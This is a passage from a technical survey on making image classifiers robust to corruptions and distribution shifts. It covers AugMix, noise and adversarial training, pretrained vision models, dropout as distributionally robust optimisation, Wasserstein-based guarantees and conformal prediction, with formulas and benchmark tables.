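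Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial and certified training made networks more robust to local corruptions such as blur, noise and pixelation, but less robust than ordinary networks to changes in brightness and contrast. This fits the idea that both methods mainly protect against small changes to an image. They add that certified training constrains a network more than is necessary to resist untargeted corruptions.

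Dividing by clean accuracy matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where all the networks have clean accuracies of about 98% to 99.6%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network in CTBench has 91.27% clean accuracy, and the best certified one at 8/255 has 54.28%. If the certified network lost no accuracy to corruption, it would score a perfect 1 but still misclassify almost half the pictures. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, an ordinary network kept about 78% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. If the ordinary CTBench network did the same, it would classify about 72% of corrupted pictures correctly, far more than the certified network could. At 2/255, the network trained with MTL-IBP would need a score of about 0.91 to match the ordinary network.

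CTBench shows that certified training can reduce the accuracy lost to some kinds of corruption. But Mao and colleagues did not include any training method designed for corruptions, so the paper doesn't show that certified training is a good way to prepare for them.

### AugMix

The best known of those methods is AugMix, a form of data augmentation. *AugMix* (2019) starts from a common failure: networks trained on a fixed set of alterations tend to memorise them. Applying many alterations in a row gives more variety but soon makes the picture unrecognisable. AugMix keeps the variety and limits the damage by mixing:

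1. Apply a short chain of simple operations to the picture, for example a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Make several such chains with different random operations, and average the resulting pictures with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original picture.

With C₁ to C_k as the chains, the new picture is

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,C_i(x),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

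where m and the weights wᵢ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The designers left out operations that match the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast.

AugMix also adds a consistency penalty to the loss. The network classifies the original picture and two mixed versions, which gives three sets of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ with average M. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

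$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_3\|M)\big]$$

which is zero only if all three agree. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "cat" 90% on the original, 90% on one mixed version and 30% on the other. The average is 70% and the penalty is about 0.19. The network can reduce it by learning to ignore whatever the mixing changed.

### Small adversarial changes and random noise

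Researchers disagreed for some years about whether adversarial training also helps against corruptions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that it should. They saw adversarial examples and errors in random noise as two forms of the same weakness. The link is geometric. If a network errs on a share μ (below one half) of a picture's noisy copies, with noise level σ, then

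$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of the copies, the bound is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, while the noise typically has a length of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. So even when errors in noise are rare, most noisy copies are very close to an error. A defence that pushes those errors further away should therefore also make the network more accurate in noise.

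Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. The network did slightly worse than an ordinary one on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and much worse on some other corruptions. They got better results by adding Gaussian noise, at a carefully tuned level, to half of the training pictures in each batch.

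Kireev and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the radius used in adversarial training. Earlier studies mostly used published networks trained to resist strong attacks, but adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C at a radius of 1/255 and not at the usual 8/255. The adversarial training rows in the table use the radii that worked best on corruptions. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

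| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix without the penalty | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
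| AugMix with the penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with the penalty and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training is two to three points more accurate than training with Gaussian noise added to every image, but adding noise to only half the images beats both. This comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and the other noise types resemble it. Noise training lowered accuracy on the weather and digital groups, while l2 adversarial training raised average accuracy in all four corruption groups. On fog and contrast, however, both did worse than ordinary training.

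On ImageNet-100, adversarial training gains less than a point. So although the choice of radius explains why some networks did badly, choosing it well doesn't make adversarial training a strong defence against corruptions on larger images.

Adding Gaussian noise to every training picture makes a network overfit to the noise level, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a length close to 0.05 × √3072, or 2.8, so the network trains almost entirely on pictures at about that distance from the originals. Kireev and colleagues found that its loss was lowest at a noise level just below 0.05 and was higher even on clean pictures. Leaving half the training pictures clean largely removes the problem.

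*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the level of corruption in both the training and test sets, and also found that accuracy at each test level was highest when the training level was about the same. No single training level is therefore best when the level in use is unknown. At every training level, though, accuracy was highest on clean test images, unlike in σ-overfitting.

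RLAT, in the table's last row, is Kireev and colleagues' own form of adversarial training. It makes small, harmful changes to the network's internal features as well as to the pixels, because distances between features match human judgements of similarity better than distances between pixels do. Adding it to AugMix gained one to two points, so adversarial training seems more useful as a supplement to augmentation than as a replacement for it.

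Augmentation also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. Kireev and colleagues found that the average gap between the two on CIFAR-10-C was 16.6 percentage points for ordinary training, 10.5 for l2 adversarial training and 6.5 for AugMix with the penalty.

*Generalist++* (2025), which tested networks only at the highest corruption severity, also shows that too much adversarial training can reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Combining adversarial with ordinary training raised a wide network's accuracy from 74.8% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 42.1% to 46.4% on CIFAR-100-C. A smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C hardly changed.

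### Augmentation helps most with damage that resembles it

AugMix leaves out the test corruptions, but some of its mixtures may still look like them. For example, averaging several shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested how much this matters in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In a first experiment, networks trained on geometric alterations did much better on motion blur than ordinary networks, while those trained on colour alterations did no better.

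Mintun and colleagues then needed a measure of resemblance. They fed pictures through an ordinary network before and after an alteration t, and recorded the average change f(t) in its last hidden layer. The distance between a set A of sampled augmentations and a corruption c is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\|$$

The minimum matters because a network can learn from a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A broad augmentation method can therefore prepare a network for many corruptions, as long as it occasionally produces something close to each.

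Researchers trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance between the training operations and the corruption clearly went with lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the distance measure represents such a simple change poorly.

If resemblance explains the success of augmentation, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and, for each data set, selected ten that were far from the originals by a similar measure. They matched the average difficulty of the new sets, CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄, to that of the old ones, so that an ordinarily trained network did about equally well on old and new. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square regions of a picture, and AutoAugment uses combinations of operations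 found by an automated search.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.0% | 72.9% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | 50.7% | 43.4% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | not tested | not tested | 59.0% | 51.7% |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions. AugMix kept about 70% of its gain on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet. Patch Gaussian kept a third of its gain on CIFAR-10 and about an eighth on ImageNet, which fits its narrow focus on noise. DeepAugment, which distorts an image's representation inside another network, gave the best results when combined with AugMix but also lost much of its gain.

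AugMix's effect varied more across individual corruptions than the averages suggest. On CIFAR-10-C̄, it raised accuracy from 57.1% to 90.2% on one kind of noise but slightly lowered it on another. On ImageNet-C̄, it gained 0.3 points on a corruption that scatters dark sparkles over the picture.

Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C̄, and three of them did better on the new set. The new corruptions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and using a different-looking set for the final test.

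### From artificial damage to new photographs

All these corruptions are computer-made. Pictures in real use also differ in where they were taken, the camera angle and the objects in view. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to these natural differences, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

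A better model usually does better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on new photographs, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but the first loses less. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the original test and acc₂ on the shifted one, they define effective robustness as

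$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy typically reach. They also record relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the defence. A useful defence needs both to be positive.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions, but models trained on them gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

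Adversarial training had the limited benefit of making models more consistent across nearly identical video frames. When a model had to classify the worst frame in each set correctly, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in one data set and 4.9 in another. But for ResNet-50, a common architecture, their accuracy on those worst frames was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower, respectively, than that of the undefended network.

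Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model with an added feature-cleaning step had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. AugMix with DeepAugment had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A model trained on extra data had the highest effective robustness, at 29.1 points.

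Larger and more varied training sets were the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. In the best case, a model trained with 300 million extra images reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on an equally large collection gained nothing. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more images of the same kind do not seem to improve robustness.

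### Large pretrained vision models

These results are dated in one respect, because many vision systems now start from models pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They measured each model's failure rate, which is the share of pictures it classified correctly before the change but incorrectly afterwards.

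Across all models, the average failure rate in per cent roughly followed

$$\text{failure rate}=55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

This gives a failure rate of 36% for models trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for those trained on 22 billion, a modest drop for about 18,000 times as much data. Even that overstates the effect of data, since models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data lowered the failure rate by only 0.5 points, while making the model ten times as large lowered it by 12.5 points.

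The choice of data matters more than these averages suggest. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected, unlabelled images and failed on 10.3% of test images. The largest SigLIP models, which were trained to match images with captions, came close but used about 155 times as many training images. Zimmerli and colleagues also compared four same-sized models of the CLIP family that were trained on different datasets. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, their failure rates ranged from 29.6% to 51.6%. The best of the four was trained on fewer images than one that failed on 45.5%.

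Extra training data helped much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections already contain drawings and paintings but few pictures with artificial noise or blur. A test may therefore no longer measure how models trained on such collections perform on new kinds of images. Checking billions of training images for similar examples is hardly practical.

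Studies disagree on how model size affects robustness. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* concludes from its own tests that robustness to corruptions does not necessarily grow with model or data size, and it calls the gains from large models negligible given the computation they need. Zimmerli and colleagues instead average over six groups of changes, only one of which is ImageNet-C, and do not weigh the gains against the computation. Their fit also compares models with different designs and training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

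Even after extra training, a network's accuracy still depends on how closely the test corruption resembles those it trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures, half of which were overlaid with a translucent geometric pattern, then tested it on a ten-class task with a denser pattern at twice the opacity. It scored 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the same network without this training. The benefit carried over to new shapes and rotations, but largely disappeared when the pattern had new colours. An off-the-shelf, medium-sized DINOv2 model that had not trained on such patterns scored 86.5% on the same task, and people scored over 93%.

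### The best record for each kind of shift

None of the 36 pretrained models was trained with a certified method, and the largest images in CTBench were Tiny ImageNet's, at 64 by 64 pixels. There is therefore little basis for judging how well interval training handles natural shifts. For the other kinds of shift, the evidence favours the following methods.

| Kind of shift | Best record | Main reservation |
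|---|---|---|
| Noise | Training with noise on half the pictures, or AugMix | Noise training can lower accuracy on weather |
| Blur and digital damage | AugMix, with some adversarial training added | Gains shrink on unfamiliar corruptions |
| Fog and low contrast | AugMix | Noise and adversarial training both do harm |
| Digits reduced to outlines | Certified training | No comparison with AugMix |
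| New photographs | Pretraining on varied data | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Paintings and other renditions | Pretraining on varied data | Similar pictures may be in the training data |

The entry for fog rests partly on how well the AugMix model did in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

Certified training and augmentation can be combined. FourierMix combines augmentation with randomised smoothing, and Mao and colleagues suggest that more varied augmentation might fix the weakness of interval-trained networks to changes in brightness and contrast. They expect this could lower certified accuracy, since the network would have to fit more varied images while keeping its intervals narrow.

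## Dropout, and guarantees over a set of distributions

The evidence for AugMix and similar methods consists of test scores, but some guarantees do cover distribution shifts. They bound a model's average loss or accuracy over a shifted data set but do not guarantee the result on any single picture. One of these guarantees applies to dropout, an empirical method that sets randomly chosen features or units to zero during training.

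### A game against nature

Ordinary training assumes that the data in use will follow the same distribution as the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes only that the distribution lies somewhere in a stated family, the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, describe it as a search for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in that set. One can picture it as a game. A statistician chooses the model's weights θ, and an opponent called nature chooses a distribution Q from the ambiguity set U:

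$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,X,Y)\big]$$

The robust loss in adversarial training has the same structure, with the threat model in place of U. The game reduces to ordinary training if U contains only the training distribution, and no model can do well if U contains every distribution.

### Why dropout is the worst noise

In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) solved this game for generalised linear models, which predict outcomes from a weighted sum of the features. These models include linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

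Nature may multiply each feature by a random factor ξ, under three rules:

- Each factor lies between 0 and 1/(1 − δ), for a fixed δ between 0 and 1.
- Each factor is 1 on average.
- The factors are independent of each other and of the data.

Blanchet and colleagues proved that nature does the most damage with

$$\xi_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability }\delta\\ 1/(1-\delta) & \text{with probability }1-\delta\end{cases}$$

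The usual form of dropout applies exactly this noise, deleting each feature with probability δ and scaling up the rest. Training with dropout is therefore the statistician's best strategy against the worst noise the rules allow.

The proof relies on the loss being convex in each factor, which means that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. When δ = 0.5, a factor ranges from 0 to 2, so the loss is at most the height of the line joining its values at 0 and 2. The average height of this line depends only on the factor's mean, which must be 1, so it is the same for any allowed noise. Noise that takes the values 0 and 2 with equal probability has an average loss equal to this height, so no other noise gives a higher average loss. Because the factors are independent, replacing their noise with this two-valued noise one factor at a time never lowers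 the average loss.

A model's dropout loss on its training data is therefore an upper bound on its average loss under every other allowed noise distribution. Adversarial training gives no such bound. In this setting, the worst distribution is known and is the same for any weights, so one can also compute the exact worst-case average loss of a model trained without dropout.

### A regression with two features

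In linear regression, the best weights under dropout have a formula:

$$\beta(\delta)=\Big(\mathbb{E}[XX^{\top}]+\tfrac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbb{E}[XX^{\top}]\Big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[YX]$$

Here diag keeps the diagonal of the matrix and sets the other entries to zero. Without the diag term, this is ordinary least squares. The term penalises large weights, much as ridge regression does, but in proportion to the size of each feature.

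Suppose there are two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the outcome Y equals the first feature. Ordinary regression gives the weights (1, 0) and predicts perfectly. With δ = 0.5, the factor δ/(1 − δ) is 1, so the formula adds 1 to each diagonal entry:

$$\beta=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.9\\0.9&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{3.19}\begin{pmatrix}1.19\\0.90\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.37\\0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

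The model now relies less on the first feature and uses the second as a partial backup. Its worst-case squared error is its ordinary error plus what the noise adds:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\beta^{\top}X)^2\big]+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[X_j^2]$$

| Weights | Error without noise | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary regression | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.37, 0.28), dropout | 0.15 | 0.37 |
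| (0, 0), always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the worst noise, the ordinary model does no better than a model that ignores its inputs. Dropout cuts the worst-case error by almost two thirds but raises the error on clean data to 0.15. The dropout model's error falls to 0.23 under milder noise, where the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

The guarantee holds only for distributions in the set. Suppose the features arrive without noise, but their correlation drops from 0.9 to 0. The ordinary model is still perfect, since Y still equals the first feature. The dropout model's error rises to 0.47, which is above its worst case of 0.37 within the set. Multiplying the features by independent factors cannot produce this shift, so the theorem does not cover it.

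The theorem also does not cover new data from the original source, because, as Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge, the distributions made by rescaling the training examples generally do not include the true one. They therefore propose another way to choose δ, which makes the dropout loss exceed the true average loss with a chosen probability. In simulations with ten features and 1,000 examples, they aimed for a probability of 90% and achieved 88%. Choosing δ by cross-validation, the usual trial-and-error method, achieved 52%. Their δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, so with plenty of data it protects against very little noise. Someone who expects missing or badly measured features would have to choose δ based on what they know about those faults.

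### Dropout in neural networks

Blanchet and colleagues extended the theorem to the last hidden layer of a neural network. The units in that layer act as the features of a generalised linear model, so the same proof applies to noise on them. They found no general result for noise on the network's inputs, but argued heuristically that dropout is close to the worst case when the factors are very close to 1.

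A guarantee about hidden units is hard to translate into one about pictures. The theorem assumes that units are multiplied by independent factors that average 1, but fog changes many units together. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dropout helps with corrupted pictures.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) observed in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* that a corruption that raises one of a neuron's inputs from 2 to 3 has the same effect on that neuron as multiplying the corresponding weight by 1.5. Their method, DAMP, therefore multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 during training. Dropout is a related method in which all the weights leaving a unit share one factor, which may be zero.

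The table shows their error rates on ImageNet as accuracies. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, and MixUp and RandAugment are forms of data augmentation. ImageNet-C̄ is the set of ten unfamiliar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues designed.

| Network | Method | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 76.4% | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| | DAMP | 76.2% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
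| ViT-S/16 | Dropout | 71.3% | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| | DAMP | 76.3% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| ViT-S/16 with MixUp and RandAugment | Dropout | 79.8% | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| | DAMP | 79.9% | 56.8% | 60.7% |

DAMP beats dropout on corrupted images in all three comparisons. Its lead is about as large on the unfamiliar corruptions as on the familiar ones, whereas AugMix lost part of its gain on the unfamiliar ones. This makes sense, because DAMP does not imitate any particular corruption. Its 11-point lead on the transformer comes partly from better clean accuracy, and shrinks to 1.5 points with strong augmentation. Every network in these tests was trained with DAMP or dropout, so the tests do not show how much dropout itself helps.

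DAMP also has a theorem, but it does not provide a usable guarantee. Trinh and colleagues prove that the loss on corrupted data is at most the loss under some change to the weights, plus a term proportional to the squared size of the weights. Both the change and the constant in that term depend on the corruption, and the theorem does not specify either.

The effect of dropout on robustness also depends on which layers use it. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) compares networks that keep dropout on when they classify. Dropout in the single layer after the feature extractor could improve robustness under shift, but adding it to more of the final layers could reduce robustness significantly, especially in simulated rain.

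### The distance between two distributions

Another group of guarantees uses an ambiguity set that contains every distribution within a given distance of the original. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one has to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{pairings}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|$$

Each x comes from P and is paired with an x′ from Q. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 each move by 1, they become 2, 3 and 4. The average move is 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. If only the 3 moves, to 6, the average move and the distance are still 1. A limit on the distance therefore allows large changes to a few examples or small changes to many.

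If a model's loss has Lipschitz constant L, its average loss can rise by at most L times the distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+L\,W(P,Q)$$

To see why, we can pair the examples so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. Within each pair, the losses differ by at most L times the distance between the two examples. Averaging over all the pairs gives the bound.

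Some simple cases reach this bound. If the loss is the number itself, L is 1, and raising every number by ρ raises the average by exactly ρ. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this fact to limit how far outside data can bias an estimate.

*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) extended the bound to deep networks. Training that lowers the sum of the average loss and ρL also lowers an upper bound on the loss under every shift of size up to ρ, which gives a theoretical reason for penalising large Lipschitz constants. To stop the bound from becoming too loose in deep networks, Cranko and colleagues suggest keeping every layer's constant at or below 1, as Lipschitz networks do.

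They also showed that adversarial attacks are a special case. An attack that moves each picture by at most ρ moves the whole distribution by at most ρ, so the worst loss over the Wasserstein ball is at least as high as the adversarial loss. It can be higher, because the ball also includes distributions in which most pictures stay the same and a few move by more than ρ.

For a classifier whose scores are 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, cross-entropy loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a shift of size 0.1 can raise the average loss by at most 0.14. Brightening every CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the full scale is a shift of up to 5.5, for which the bound is 7.8. Giving all ten classes equal probability results in a loss of only 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be useful for that change. The bound also doesn't apply to accuracy, which has no Lipschitz constant because predictions switch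 abruptly from right to wrong at a decision boundary.

### Certified accuracy under a shift

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses smoothing with random noise to bound a model's accuracy. The model alters each picture at random before classifying it, for example by changing its colours. It classifies only one altered copy, whereas ordinary randomised smoothing takes a vote over many. Because the alteration is random, the chance that the model is right changes gradually as the picture changes.

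Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on how far the distributions of altered copies can differ for two pictures at distance d. A value of 0 means that they are identical, and a value of 1 that they may not overlap at all. If ψ is a concave, increasing function, then for every shifted distribution Q within Wasserstein distance ε of P,

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(P)-\mathrm{acc}(Q)\,\big|\;\le\;\psi(\varepsilon)$$

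The proof again pairs each original picture with a shifted one. For any network, the chances of a correct answer on two pictures at distance d differ by at most ψ(d). The average difference over all pairs is therefore at most the average of ψ(d), which is at most ψ of the average distance because ψ is concave.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 for the changes in the table below. In the table, Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve below that point, the reverse of Φ⁻¹.

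| Change to the pictures | Random alteration before classifying | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of red, green and blue | Gaussian noise on the strengths, level σ | 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 |
| Strength of red, green and blue | Keep one random colour channel, rescaled | 0 |
| Hue | Random rotation of the colour wheel | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform noise between 0 and a | ε/a, at most 1 |
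| Pixel values, l2 distance | Gaussian noise on the pixels, level σ | 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 |

Colour distance is measured in doublings, so doubling the red values and leaving green and blue alone is a change of size 1, however much the pixel values change. With σ = 10, one of the paper's settings, a shift of size 1 can lower accuracy by at most 4.0 points, and a shift of size 5 by at most 19.7 points.

Noise of that size typically makes a channel hundreds of times stronger or weaker, so after rescaling, one channel usually dominates the picture. Keeping only one channel, chosen at random, achieves this directly and gives a better guarantee. If a colour shift multiplies the red values by some number, rescaling the red channel undoes it, so the model has the same accuracy for a shift of any size. The certified accuracy was 87.1%.

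The guarantee for hue works in the same way. A random rotation over the full colour wheel erases any earlier rotation, so the certified accuracy was 87.9% for every hue shift. In both cases the model discards the information that the shift could change, as PatchCleanser does when it masks a patch. This reduces clean accuracy somewhat. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Kireev and colleagues' tests reached 95.1%, although it was a different network.

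Kumar and colleagues also tested two networks without the random alteration on randomly shifted pictures. For small shifts, the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound for the worst shift, was often higher than the accuracy of a network trained on unaltered pictures and tested on random shifts. It was close to, but not above, the accuracy of a network trained on randomly altered pictures. Data augmentation therefore did about as well as the certified method on the shifts they tried, but the certificate also covers every other shift of the same type and size, including one that an attacker designs.

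The certificate is also quick to compute. Computing it for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, and it holds with 99.9% confidence. Ordinary smoothing needs a similar number of samples to certify a single image. However, users learn only how many answers will be right on average, not which ones.

The theorem applies only if the distance and the type of change are fixed in advance and two changes in a row equal a single change of the combined size. Kumar and colleagues leave weather, among other harder cases, to future work. Using pixel distance does not solve the problem, because at σ = 0.5 the guaranteed accuracy for pictures brightened by a tenth is practically zero.

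The labels must also stay the same. The definition puts two examples with different labels infinitely far apart, so a change in the mix of classes, such as more cats and fewer dogs, makes the distance between the distributions infinite. The guarantee then no longer applies, even if every picture looks as it did before.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

All these guarantees assume that the future shift belongs to the chosen set, and recent work still makes this assumption. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) treats the radius of the Wasserstein ball as a transport budget and guarantees protection if the true test distribution lies inside the ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares DRO with conformal prediction, which returns a range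 of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Either method can allow for a shift of size η by widening its threshold by η, but the user still has to supply η.

The existing theory for choosing the radius covers a different problem, in which the only error comes from having a limited sample. It gives a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. With m ≥ 2 features, that radius shrinks like N^(−1/m) as the number N of examples grows. Halving it takes 2^m times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much for ten features and an unattainable amount for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture.

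Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, instead estimates the radius from past tasks. One model predicts the distribution, and another predicts the error of that prediction. The method then adds a safety margin to the predicted error. With 99 past tasks and a target of 95%, it sorts the amounts by which the true error exceeded the predicted error from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the margin. The resulting ball contains the true distribution at least 95% of the time, provided that the old and new tasks are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

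Guo first tested this on 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems. The balls contained the true distribution in 95.5% of them, with an average radius of 10.0. Balls with a fixed radius of about 26.6 contained it in 99.1%. The choice of radius did not affect any decision, because in this problem the radius changes only the estimated worst-case cost, not the best order.

Guo then varied the conditions, using 1,000 tasks for each. The table gives the share of tasks in which the ball contained the true distribution, as measured by an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. The simpler method centres its ball on past data and uses no predictive model.

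| Conditions | Predictive model | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to past tasks | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Unseen low values | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Unseen high values | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Predictive model built on a wrong assumption | 19.4% | 68.9% |

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, rather than that the user knows the size of the shift. If they don't, a ball with a nominal 95% guarantee may contain the true distribution less than a fifth of the time.

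Adjusting the radius continually works better if feedback keeps arriving. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with a sudden change, a set whose radius grew after misses contained the true distribution 94.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a fixed rule. It still took 123 observations to recover after the change, so it offers little protection when the shift begins.

Other work relaxes the assumption about the type of shift. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows two kinds of change at once. Most inputs may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of them may change in any way at all. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same set to safe planning and writes it as

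$$\min_{\text{pairings}}\;P\big(\|x-x'\|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\rho$$

This suits a camera whose pictures are usually a little noisy and occasionally blocked completely. It also turns certificates for individual pictures into a guarantee for the whole data set. If a classifier has 64% certified accuracy at radius ε, and at most 5% of the pictures change by more than ε, its accuracy after the shift is at least 59%. The user still has to know how rare the large changes are, but no longer has to describe them.

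*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) also allows the relation between inputs and labels to change. The method uses a Wasserstein bound to separate the effect of changes in the inputs from that of changes in this relation, then trains a model to make the bound small. On six data sets, this reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to as little as 3.2%, with answer sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the data in use, so it needs some information about those data.

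### DRO on tables of real data

Robust training can bring little or no benefit if the ambiguity set is wrong. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares methods on tables of real records, such as medical and employment data, whose distribution differs between training and use. On the shifted data, a network trained with DRO predicted sepsis with 92.5% accuracy and unemployment with 96.1%, compared with 92.5% and 96.0% for an ordinary network.

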